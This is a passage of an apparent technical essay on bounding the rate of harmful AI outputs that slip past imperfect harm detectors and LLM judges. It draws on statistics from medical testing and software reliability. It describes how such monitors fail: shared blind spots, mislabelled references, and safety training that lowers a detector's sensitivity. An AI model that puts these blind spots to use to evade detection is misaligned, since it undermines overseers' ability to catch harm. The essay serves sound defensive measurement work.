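Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that well-tuned PPI++ does better still. They also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used each method to estimate how often voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to a rival when only 10% of the votes were available. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the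 true rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. Feng and colleagues likewise found that prediction-powered methods usually beat their own test.

These comparisons favour prediction-powered inference when the labelled outputs are a random sample of the traffic. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates what happens when they are not. The true rate in the traffic stayed at 50% while the rate in the labelled set varied from 25% to 75%, and the judge's error rate on each kind of output stayed the same. The Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased, but the prediction-powered estimate became biased.

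This matters for harm detection because developers usually put many harmful examples in their calibration sets to measure misses. Suppose half of the calibration set for detector A is harmful. The detector misses 5% of the harmful half and raises almost no false alarms on the other half, so its flag rate on the set is about 2.4 percentage points below the human harm rate. The basic method would add those 2.4 points to the 0.2% flag rate in real traffic and report a harm rate of about 2.6%, although the true rate is 0.1%. Rogan-Gladen would be right on average, because it only needs *s* and *f* to be the same in the calibration set and real traffic.

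A random sample avoids this bias, but at a harm rate of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 outputs would usually show no misses even if the detector missed most harm. Chen and colleagues simulated true rates between 10% and 90%, so their results provide little evidence about harms this rare. For rare harms, it is more defensible to measure *s* on a separate set of harmful outputs, review a sample of the flags, and use the conservative formula.

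Human labels alone can also be the better choice for common outcomes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena data, and none gave a Rogan-Gladen estimate with lower variance than the average of the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a GPT-4.1-mini judge did give a lower-variance estimate.

### When sensitivity is known only within a range

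Sometimes the evidence about *s* is a set of tests that disagree, or an expert's judgement, and a confidence limit would give a false impression of precision. Stoye (2021), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, deals with this problem for early COVID-19 testing. He assumes only that sensitivity lies somewhere in a stated interval, and derives the range of infection rates consistent with the test results. If everyone is tested and there are no false positives, the range is

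p / (highest s) ≤ h ≤ p / (lowest s)

Stoye used sensitivities from 70% to 95%. With the running case's flag rate of 0.2%, those sensitivities would imply a harm rate between 0.21% and 0.29%, a range that more traffic would not narrow.

The true harm rate in the running case is 0.1%, which is below the range. The lower end is wrong because it holds only if the detector has no false positives, a reasonable assumption for the virus tests Stoye studied but a poor one for harm detectors. The upper end is valid at any false alarm rate. To correct the lower end, the developer can put the highest plausible *f* into the Rogan-Gladen formula. If *f* could be as high as the flag rate, the lower end is zero.

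Stoye also covers the case where only part of the population is tested. A developer faces the same problem when it runs an expensive judge on only a fraction of the outputs. Without further assumptions, every unchecked output might be harmful, so checking 10% of the traffic leaves an upper bound above 90%. Stoye lowers the bound by assuming that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people. The overall rate then cannot exceed the rate among the tested, so *p* / (lowest *s*), with *p* now measured on the tested group, is again an upper bound for the whole population. A developer can make the same argument if the checked outputs are a random sample or were selected by a method that actually favours harmful ones. The argument fails for a new kind of harm that the selection method ranks as safe.

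Stoye cautions that a test's sensitivity can vary with who takes it. People without symptoms may carry less virus, for example, which makes their infections harder to detect. The interval for *s* has to be wide enough to include the sensitivity in the population under study, and data from another population may not be enough to determine that width.

### A detector that flags nothing

A flag rate of zero is reassuring only to the extent that separate evidence shows the detector is sensitive. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic gate on a food-ordering agent recorded no failures in a batch of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations.

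The Rogan-Gladen formula cannot correct this result. With *p* = 0, its numerator is −*f*, so the estimate is zero or negative for any useful detector.

The bound from the conservative formula depends heavily on separate evidence of the detector's sensitivity. With no flags in 100 outputs, the upper limit on *p* is 3.6%. The harm rate is then at most 3.8% if earlier tests showed that *s* was at least 95%, but the bound is 18% if they showed only that it was at least 20%. With no flags in a million outputs, the corresponding bounds are about 4 and 18 per million, so even a weak detector that flags nothing gives strong evidence of a low harm rate if there is enough traffic and a reliable lower limit on *s*. The ordering agent's gate had caught none of 23 known defects, so its lower limit on *s* was zero and the formula gives no bound.

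The gate reported no failures because engineers had set it to record one only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It did not read the LLM judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and 114 of these described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. The judge's scoring form had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

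A test of the judge's written notes would have found a much higher sensitivity than a test of the gate. The *s* in the formula must therefore be the sensitivity of the whole system that produces the flags counted in *p*, including the scoring form, the threshold and the software that acts on the score. Sending known harmful outputs through the live system measures this sensitivity directly, and would quickly have shown that the gate was disconnected.

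### Reusing sensitivity on another model

Labelling harmful outputs is expensive, so developers have a strong incentive to measure *s* once and reuse it for each new model. This reuse is valid under the Rogan-Gladen correction if the detector's behaviour depends only on whether an output is harmful. In practice, its behaviour may also depend on length, style or the kind of mistake a model tends to make.

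Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with judges that graded answers to exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepted, was 98.8% for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 74.6% for answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used the error rates measured on Qwen to correct both models' scores, Gemma appeared to be 33 percentage points less accurate than Qwen. It was actually 4.8 points more accurate, and the 95% interval excluded the true difference by a wide margin.

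If the same drop occurred in a harm detector, the bound *p*/*s* would be too low by about a quarter. Undetected harm would increase far more, from about one missed harmful output for every 82 caught at 98.8% sensitivity to about one for every three caught at 74.6%.

Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Finding no clear difference is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in overall judge quality included zero, yet the shared correction produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points between two models of almost equal accuracy. Prediction-powered inference also normally needs new human labels for each model, and Fiedler shows that an unbiased version that uses another model's labels reduces to the Rogan-Gladen formula.

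Safety training can lower *s*. Suppose a model produces 1,000 harmful outputs a month, of which the detector catches 950. The developer trains the next version to avoid whatever the detector flags, which removes 90% of the harmful outputs that the detector can catch and none of the rest. The new model produces 145 harmful outputs a month, and the detector catches 95. Its sensitivity has dropped from 95% to 66%, although the detector is unchanged. Even if reviewers confirm all 95 flags, dividing by the old sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 harmful outputs with 5 undetected, when 50 are still undetected.

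## When the reference labels miss the same harms as the detector

The bounds in the last two sections assume that the reference labels are correct. When a harmful output is mislabeled as harmless, it is left out of the sensitivity test, so the detector's failure to flag it isn't counted.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful outputs. The reference labels mark 800 of them as harmful. The detector flags 760 of those 800 and 20 of the other 200.

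| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference finds** | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| **Reference misses** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **Total** | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The tester can use only the top row, because the other 200 outputs are labeled "harmless". The detector's apparent sensitivity (measured against the reference labels) is 760/800, or 95%. Its true sensitivity is 780/1,000, or 78%. The true miss rate is therefore 22%, more than four times the apparent 5%.

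A confidence limit gives no protection. For 40 misses in 800, the Clopper-Pearson limit is about 6.5%, still far below 22%.

The risk is greatest when the reference resembles the detector, as when one language model grades another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used the most accurate model from a provider to judge the answers of other models. The judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

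Reference labels can also miss a lot of harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with the majority label of human annotators on 596 completions. Three small language models detected 6%, 17% and 65% of the completions labeled harmful, while a classifier built for the task detected 97%.

### Which way the error goes

Apparent sensitivity is not always too high. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, split its error into two parts. False alarms in the reference usually lower it: the detector rightly ignores a harmless output, and the tester counts a miss. Errors that the detector and the reference share raise it. If the reference raises no false alarms, only the shared misses matter:

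apparent sensitivity − true sensitivity = ξ / (sensitivity of the reference)

ξ is the share of harmful outputs that the detector and the reference labels both flag, minus the share they would both flag if their errors were independent. In the example, both flag 76%. If their errors were independent, both would flag 78% × 80% = 62.4%, so ξ is 13.6 percentage points. Dividing ξ by 0.80, the share of harmful outputs that the reference labels flag, gives 17 percentage points. This is the gap between the detection rate measured against the reference labels (95%) and the detector's true rate (78%).

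If the errors are independent, the apparent sensitivity is therefore either correct or too low. It can be much too low when harm is rare. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the reference wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless outputs as harmful. More than half of its harmful labels are then wrong, and a detector with a true sensitivity of 78% would appear to have a sensitivity of about 35%. This could lead someone to reject a good detector, but an upper limit on misses would still hold. The limit fails when the reference and the detector miss the same harms.

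### What the data allow without independence

*Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2023) works out which values of sensitivity and specificity remain possible when nobody knows how the errors of a test and its reference are related. This approach is called partial identification because the data and assumptions give a range instead of a single value. The tester needs a random sample and must know the reference's sensitivity and specificity, either exactly or within a stated set. The reference must also flag true cases at a higher rate than other cases.

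Suppose the tester knows that the reference finds 80% of harmful outputs and raises no false alarms. If it found 800, there are 1,000 harmful outputs in total, and it missed 200. The detector caught 760 of the 800, but the tester doesn't know how many of the other 200 it caught. Its sensitivity is therefore between 76%, if it caught none of them, and 96%, if it caught them all.

The top of this range requires the detector to have flagged at least 200 outputs that the reference called harmless. If *D* is the number of such flags, and at least 200 outputs have no flag from either, the limits are

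760 / 1,000 ≤ s ≤ (760 + min(D, 200)) / 1,000

Detector A in the running case flags 2,000 outputs in all, so its *D* is 1,240 and the full range from 76% to 96% is possible. If it flagged only 780, its *D* would be 20 and the range would shrink to between 76% and 78%.

Sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together within the range. The number of flags is fixed, so each extra harmful output that the detector caught means one fewer false alarm. With 2,000 flags, a sensitivity of 76% goes with 1,240 false alarms and a sensitivity of 96% with 1,040. Obradović proves that every such pair between the two ends fits the data, so only new data or a further assumption can narrow the range.

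One assumption he considers is a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference misses a case, the detector is at least as likely to miss it as to catch it. The detector then caught at most 100 of the 200 cases the reference missed, and the range becomes 76% to 86%. The assumption is plausible for two similar language models, but it lowers only the top of the range. The bottom stays at 76%, so the assumption doesn't tighten a developer's upper limit on misses.

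If the reference raises no false alarms, the detector's lowest possible sensitivity is its apparent sensitivity times the reference's sensitivity, 95% × 80% = 76%, so its miss rate is at most 24%. If the developer knows only that the reference finds between 70% and 90% of harm, the cautious choice is 70%, which raises the limit on the miss rate to 33.5%. When both sensitivities are estimated from samples, the calculation needs a lower confidence limit for each.

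Obradović applied the method to BinaxNOW, a rapid COVID-19 antigen test that its maker had compared with PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. PCR misses infections when the swab picks up no virus, and an antigen test on a swab from the same place will probably miss them too. Based on earlier studies, he assumed that PCR finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives.

In the study behind the test's emergency authorisation, 460 people with recent symptoms took both tests. Both were positive for 99 people, PCR alone for 18, and the antigen test alone for 5. The apparent miss rate was 18/117, or 15.4%. But if PCR finds 90% of infections, there were 130 infected people, including 13 whom PCR missed. The antigen test caught at most 5 of those 13. It therefore missed between 26 and 31 of the 130, or 20.0% to 23.9%.

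The apparent figure is outside this range. It could be right only if the antigen test had caught 11 of the 13, but only 5 people had a positive antigen test and a negative PCR. That small number is evidence against independence. In the harm example, a *D* of 1,240 is compatible with independence, so the same argument doesn't work.

The tendency to wrongly agree made no difference in this sample, because 5 is already less than half of 13. In a separate group of 877 people without symptoms, it raised the lower bound on the miss rate from about 29% to 33%, and the upper bound was 38%.

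Measuring the reference's sensitivity seems to require another reference, and so on without end. Obradović accepts this objection, but replies that the usual practice makes an even stronger assumption, that the reference is always right. His 90% figure rests partly on a study that used other assays to retest the original samples of patients whose first PCR test was negative and a later one positive. A developer can likewise re-examine outputs that the reference cleared, but this check will also miss harms that nobody ever notices.

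### Single answers from assumed independence

Capture-recapture does not require knowing the reference's sensitivity. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in another. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains that, for factory inspectors, the method needs the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found. Totals such as *D* are therefore not enough.

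If the detector and the reference err independently, the detector's share of the reference's finds should equal its share of all harmful outputs. The estimated total is then

800 × 780 / 760 = 821

The true total is 1,000 harmful outputs. The two detectors together found 820 of them, so 180 remain undiscovered, but the estimate implies that only one does. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the overlap would have been 624 and the formula would have given 1,000. A large overlap can mean that both detectors found nearly everything or that both found the same easy cases, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts.

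When detectors tend to miss the same outputs, capture-recapture underestimates total harm and overestimates the detectors' sensitivity. Both errors reverse when the detectors specialise in different harms. False alarms also inflate the estimated total, because the method counts them as harms that only one detector found.

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard labelled 62 of 400 model responses unsafe, and a judge based on DeepSeek labelled 49 unsafe, including 36 of those 62. The paper treats Llama Guard as the reference, which gives the DeepSeek judge a miss rate of 42%. Reversing the roles gives Llama Guard a miss rate of 27%. The capture-recapture estimate is 84 harmful responses, compared with the 75 that at least one judge flagged. Shared misses would make this estimate too low and false alarms would make it too high, but the table doesn't show which error is larger.

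Latent class models extend the idea to detectors that raise false alarms. The true label is the latent, or unobserved, class. In the version that Hui and Walter published in 1980, two tests examine two populations. Each population supplies three independent proportions, which makes six equations for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two false alarm rates and two rates of disease. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions. The rates of disease must differ, each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the tests must err independently. Independence enters through the formula for the share that both tests flag:

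s₁ · s₂ · h + f₁ · f₂ · (1 − h)

Without independence, the model has to include the dependence within the true cases and within the rest, so the six equations no longer determine the answer.

The independence assumption can be wrong even when the model fits the data well. Suppose the pattern in the worked example recurs in two sets of traffic with different harm rates, and neither the detector nor the reference raises false alarms. The independence model fits both sets perfectly, but it gives sensitivities of 95% and 97% when the true values are 78% and 80%, and its estimated harm rates are 18% too low. Subtil and colleagues cite Albert and Dodd's result that models with different dependence structures can fit equally well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

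In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) reject the independence assumption for panels of language models because the models share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. They prove that without independence or outside calibration, the answers of any number of models are compatible with any harm rate from 0% to 100%. The models might produce the same pattern of flags on harmful outputs as on harmless ones, in which case the flags carry no information. Asking more models, or asking the same model repeatedly, does not rule this out.

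### Looking where both agree

The 180 shared misses are among the outputs that both the detector and the reference labelled harmless. Many published checks exclude such outputs. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a review of 3,107 apparent errors by a safety classifier found that 19.4% were mistakes in the benchmark labels. *GLiGuard* (2026) examines cases where another classifier disagreed with its benchmark, and concludes that the true false alarm rate is lower than the measured one. Both may be right about the cases they examined, but neither review could find harmful outputs that the classifier and the benchmark both labelled safe, because each covered only disagreements between the two.

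Medical statisticians call this method discrepant analysis. In the worked example, a flawless review of every disagreement would add the detector's 20 extra finds to the reference's 800. The detector's estimated sensitivity would become 780/820, or 95.1%, slightly further from the truth than before. Subtil and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate for estimating sensitivity. But in their own calculations, for a scenario where tests erred independently and the reference found 60% of cases, the method overstated sensitivity by only 2 to 5 percentage points and usually came closer to the truth than the alternatives they compared.

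Expert labels on a random subset can reveal shared misses. In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), three annotators labelled 375 randomly chosen responses without seeing the LLM judge's scores. By majority vote, they labelled 240 harmful. The judge had missed 19 of these, a miss rate of 7.9% with an upper limit of about 11%. Hiding the scores matters because annotators who see them may copy the judge's mistakes.

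This check needed few labels because most of the responses were harmful. In a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, the detector and reference from the worked example would both label about 1,180 outputs harmless, and a random sample of 100 of those would contain about 15 harmful ones. In live traffic, finding shared misses would take as many labels as the audit of unflagged outputs.

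Human annotators make mistakes too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of the prompts, and agreement among the annotators was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers had selected prompts that were difficult for an ensemble of classifiers, so these figures probably overstate disagreement on ordinary prompts. But difficult prompts are also where labels and detectors are most likely to miss the same harms.

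*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) corrects for known human error rates, but it assumes that the human and the judge err independently. If disguised recipes look ordinary to both, their errors are not independent, and the correction no longer reliably accounts for the harms they both miss. Expert labels are worth paying for only where the experts can recognise harms that the detector cannot.

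### References of a different kind

Independence is more believable when the reference works differently from the detector. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of a bacterial infection in sheep and goats, treated two ELISA tests as independent of a PCR test but did not assume they were independent of each other, because both measured the same biological process. For a model's outputs, a different kind of reference might involve running suspicious code in an isolated environment or having a chemist check whether a procedure would work.

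Adding such a reference helps even if the developer keeps the old one. Suppose the new reference finds 60% of harmful outputs, raises no false alarms, and errs independently of both the detector and the old reference. Counting an output as harmful if either reference finds it raises the combined sensitivity to 92%. The detector's apparent sensitivity then falls from 95% to 84%, much closer to the true 78%. In practice, the false alarms of both references also accumulate, and for rare harms they can outnumber the correctly labeled harmful outputs.

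Using a different method does not guarantee independence, though. Subtil and colleagues note that tests can miss the same cases because severe cases are easier for any test to find. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are blatant, and both the detector and the reference catch all of them. Of the subtle half, the detector catches 56% and the reference independently catches 60%. Their overall sensitivities are again 78% and 80%, but the detector's apparent sensitivity is 83.5%. The two share no training data or method in this example, so the overestimate arises only because some harms are easier for both to spot.

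### Checks that need no labels

Disagreement between two detectors can show that one of them misses cases, even without reliable reference labels. Mattner and Mattner (2012), in *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test*, compared two tests for a gut infection on 256 samples. A slow test that grew the bacteria first was positive alone in 20 samples, a quick test was positive alone in 4, and both were positive in 22. They assumed only that the slow test's specificity was at least as high as the quick test's. Under that assumption, the quick test's sensitivity was at most 83% with 95% confidence, so it missed at least 17% of infections. Because the method gives only an upper bound on sensitivity, it can show that a detector is poor but not that it is good.

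*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same idea to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each judge. A program then goes through every possible count of correct labels of each kind and checks whether all the judges could meet their minimums, given the labels they assigned. If no combination of counts works, at least one judge must be below its minimum.

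For example, suppose two judges label the same 100 outputs, and the user requires each to be right on at least 80% of the harmful outputs and 80% of the harmless ones. One judge flags 10 outputs, which meets the standard only if at most 12 outputs are harmful. The other flags 60, which meets it only if at least 50 are harmful. The judges can't both meet the standard, so the alarm goes off, but it doesn't show which judge is at fault.

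The paper's own example is less convincing because it contains an error. In 25 comparisons, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. The paper concludes that the two graders cannot both be at least 50% accurate on every label, but the published counts allow it. If the correct labels were 4 wins for model A, 16 wins for model B and 5 ties, both graders could have been right at least 60% of the time on each label. The error does not affect the logic of the method.

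The alarm can also test the reference labels by treating them as one more judge. But as Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges, it cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes. In the worked example, a user might require the detector and the reference each to find at least 90% of harmful outputs. If the reference labels were all correct, the reference would find 100% and the detector 95%. Both could logically meet the requirement, so the alarm stays off, even though the reference actually finds only 80% of harmful outputs and the detector 78%.

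## Bounding the chance that several detectors miss together

In the running case, a harmful output reaches the user only if detectors A, B and C all fail to flag it. Their miss rates of at most 5%, 8% and 10% don't determine how often this happens, because the three may miss the same outputs or different ones. Eslamimehr proves three upper bounds on the joint miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that every detector misses. For A, B and C, the bounds range from 0.04% to 5%, depending on what the developer assumes about how much their misses overlap.

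### The minimum, the product and the common cause

With no assumption about overlap, the joint miss rate is at most the smallest single miss rate:

joint miss rate ≤ min(e₁, e₂, e₃)

Every joint miss is also a miss by A, so joint misses cannot outnumber A's misses. The same is true for B and C, so the joint miss rate is at most the lowest of the three miss rates, which is A's 5%. The separate miss rates alone can't give a lower limit, because B and C might miss every harmful output that A misses, and the joint miss rate would then equal A's.

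If the detectors miss independently, the joint miss rate is at most the product:

joint miss rate ≤ e₁ · e₂ · e₃

If the detectors are independent, B misses the same share of harmful outputs whether or not A has missed them, and C misses the same share of whatever A and B let through. The bound is then 5% × 8% × 10% = 0.04%, which is 125 times lower than the 5% minimum. This bound requires more than independence between each pair, because detectors that are independent in pairs but not as a set could still jointly miss 0.4%. Eslamimehr calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact", because detectors that share training data, base models, definitions of harm or infrastructure fail together.

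The common-cause bound lies between these extremes. Suppose that a common cause, such as an unfamiliar language, is present in at most a share γ of harmful outputs, and that the detectors miss independently on the rest. Then

joint miss rate ≤ γ + (1 − γ) · e₁ · e₂ · e₃

The proof splits the harmful outputs by whether the common cause is present. When it is present, every detector could miss every output, which adds at most γ to the bound. The product applies to the remaining outputs. With γ = 1%, the bound is 1% + 99% × 0.04%, or about 1.04%.

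Nearly all of that figure comes from γ, which adding detectors cannot reduce. Ten more detectors with miss rates of 10% would shrink the product almost to zero, but the bound would still be 1.00%, because in the worst case the new detectors also miss everything in the common-cause group. To certify a joint miss rate below a target δ, a developer therefore needs γ to be no higher than δ, and the product to be no higher than (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). When γ is 1%, the developer cannot certify a target of 0.5%, however good the individual detectors are. If the developer could reduce γ to 0.4%, A, B and C would meet the target with a bound of 0.44%. Eslamimehr uses this result to argue for detectors from different vendors, with different training data and different kinds of input.

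The floor at γ limits what the developer can certify from these assumptions, but the true joint miss rate may be lower, since some detectors may catch harm even when the common cause is present. Testing for this can also lower the certified rate. If a test on harmful outputs in the unfamiliar language showed that A misses at most 30% of them, applying the minimum bound within that group would reduce the group's contribution from 1% to 0.3% and the whole bound to 0.34%. So a new detector can help if it catches harm that the others miss, but the developer has to show this with examples from the common-cause group.

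All three bounds use miss rates that are upper confidence limits, and any of these limits may be wrong. The minimum bound depends only on A's limit, as long as the developer chose A before seeing the test results. The product depends on all three limits, so the developer has to divide the 5% chance of error among them and calculate each at about 98.3% confidence. The common-cause formula adds γ as a fourth uncertain input, which raises the required confidence to 98.75% for each.

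### Which miss rates the common-cause formula needs

The miss rates in the common-cause formula are the rates on harmful outputs *without* the common cause. A test on ordinary traffic measures a mixture:

ordinary miss rate = g · (miss rate with the cause) + (1 − g) · (miss rate without it)

Here g is the share of harmful test outputs in which the cause is present. If the detector misses at least as often with the cause as without it, the mixture is at least as high as the rate the formula needs, so the ordinary rate is a safe substitute for it. This condition usually holds, because a common cause by definition makes misses more likely.

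An exception would be a detector that flags everything in a language it does not recognise. It misses less when the cause is present, so its ordinary miss rate is slightly too low for the formula. The error is small when the cause is rare. If the cause is no more common in the test than γ, the miss rate without the cause cannot exceed the ordinary rate divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 1%, A's 5% becomes 5.05%. With the same adjustment to B and C, the bound is still 1.04%.

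Finding a defensible value for γ is much harder, because it has to cover every common cause, including those nobody has thought of. Eslamimehr says developers should estimate it from red-team exercises and tests for changes in traffic. Showing with 95% confidence that γ is at most 1% would take 299 random harmful outputs with no common cause in any of them, by the Clopper-Pearson calculation, and somebody would have to be able to recognise any common cause that was present.

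A developer with 299 such outputs can more simply run all three detectors on them and count the joint misses. If there are none, the joint miss rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the dependence between the detectors. The common-cause formula is more useful when the evidence about γ comes from somewhere else. For example, a developer might know the languages of several thousand past harmful outputs but no longer be able to run the detectors on them.

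### Correlation between two detectors

For two detectors, the joint miss rate follows exactly from the separate miss rates and the correlation between misses. Give each harmful output a 1 for a detector that misses it and a 0 for a detector that catches it, and let ρ be the correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros. Then

joint miss rate = e₁e₂ + ρ · √[ e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂) ]

This is a rearrangement of the definition of correlation, so it requires no assumption about how the detectors work. For A and B, the product is 0.4% and the square root is 5.9%. Each 0.1 of correlation therefore adds about 0.59 percentage points to the joint miss rate, so a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles it, from 0.4% to 0.99%.

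Unequal miss rates limit how high the correlation can go. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller miss rate, e₁, which implies that

ρ ≤ √[ e₁(1 − e₂) / ( e₂(1 − e₁) ) ]

For A and B, the highest possible correlation is 0.78. If one detector misses 1% of harmful outputs and another misses 20%, it is only 0.20. At that correlation, the weaker detector misses everything the better one misses and so adds no protection, even though 0.20 looks close to independence. The correlation between A and B also cannot fall below −0.07, because their joint miss rate cannot be negative. A reported correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the two miss rates.

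The correlation must also be measured on harmful outputs only. Across all traffic, two good detectors agree almost perfectly, because both flag most harmful outputs and pass most harmless ones. That agreement does not measure how often both miss the same harmful output.

Pairwise joint miss rates cap the joint miss rate of three or more detectors, although pairwise correlations do not determine it. If A, B and C all miss an output, then A and B both miss it. If all three pairs had a correlation of 0.1, the pairwise joint miss rates would be 0.99% for A and B, 1.15% for A and C, and 1.61% for B and C. The lowest of these, 0.99%, is an upper bound for all three together and for any larger set that includes A and B. It is slightly tighter than the common-cause bound of 1.04%, and it requires neither a value for γ nor any assumption of independence. In practice, a developer would use a confidence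 limit as the cap, which is about 1.3% if A and B both miss the same 2 of 500 random harmful outputs.

### Harms that every detector finds hard

Unrelated detectors can miss the same outputs simply because some harms are harder to spot, as the earlier example of blatant and subtle harms showed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the size of this effect for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams to the same specification would fail independently, which would make several programs running side by side far more reliable than one.

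For each input, Eckhardt and Lee considered all the programs that programmers might write for the task, and the share θ of them that would fail. Later papers call θ the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which equals

(average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

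The squared average is the product of the two failure rates. Variance is never negative, so the true chance that both programs fail is at least this product, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult. Developing the programs independently therefore does not make their failures independent. When one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

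Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to procedures for finding faults in a program. Finding faults is very close to detecting harm, and θ here is the chance that a procedure overlooks a particular fault. They also proved that running the same procedure twice finds fewer faults than it would if the two runs missed faults independently. The same should be true of a language model that judges each output twice with some randomness in its answers.

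Suppose that 90% of harmful outputs are easy and each detector misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each detector misses half. Within each group, the detectors miss independently. Each detector's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, and the product for two detectors is 0.35%. The true joint miss rate is

0.9 × (1%)² + 0.1 × (50%)² ≈ 2.5%

The joint miss rate is about seven times the product of the two detectors' individual miss rates. Hard outputs make up 85% of what the first detector misses, so the second detector also misses about 43% of what the first missed, instead of the 5.9% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.39. A third detector of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 1.25%, about 60 times the product of the three individual rates. After that, each new detector only halves the joint miss rate, because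 it catches half of the hard outputs that remain.

The gap can be much larger when failures are rare and most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of the demands on a program cause no failures. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if the two failed independently.

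Varying difficulty can also make the common-cause bound false. Suppose a developer sets γ at 1% to allow for unfamiliar languages and uses the two detectors above on everything else. The formula gives 1% + 99% × 0.35%, or about 1.3%, but the joint miss rate in the familiar languages alone is 2.5%. The developer could include all the hard outputs in the common cause, but γ would then be at least 10%, and the minimum bound of 5.9% would be tighter.

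The problem also remains if we measure miss rates by topic or language, multiply them within each group and add up the results. Littlewood and colleagues point out that difficulty usually also varies within such groups, so the total is normally a lower bound on the joint miss rate. In the example, if every language had the same mix of easy and hard outputs, splitting the data by language would again give the product of 0.35%.

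### Detectors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the same outputs are hard for both detectors. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop by different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = e₁e₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

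A covariance can be negative, in which case the detectors miss together less often than independent detectors would. The table keeps the previous example's miss rates, so 10% of harmful outputs are still hard for each detector, but varies how many are hard for both.

| Harmful outputs that are hard for both detectors | Joint miss rate | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 7 times as high |
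| 5% | 1.3% | nearly 4 times as high |
| 1% | 0.35% | equal |
| None | 0.11% | about a third |

Each detector misses 5.9% of harmful outputs in every row, so testing each detector alone could not distinguish between the rows. A developer choosing a second detector should therefore test the candidates on harmful outputs that the first detector missed.

Littlewood and Miller also show how to divide a fixed number of detectors among several methods. If the methods are equally good on average and one flag is enough, the best set uses every available method and spreads the detectors as evenly as possible. With five detectors and three methods, a split of two, two and one is better than three, one and one. The result depends on the methods being equally good. Littlewood and colleagues note that a second method can fail on very different inputs from the first and still be so unreliable that two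 programs built by the first method would be a better pair.

A negative covariance would make the product a safe upper bound, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. The models also describe averages over many possible programs, and a particular set can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Groups of three versions that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

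They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence in the system they built. They calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The equivalent for a set of harm detectors would be to run them on about 4,600 random harmful outputs and find that at least one detector caught each output.

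### The beta factor

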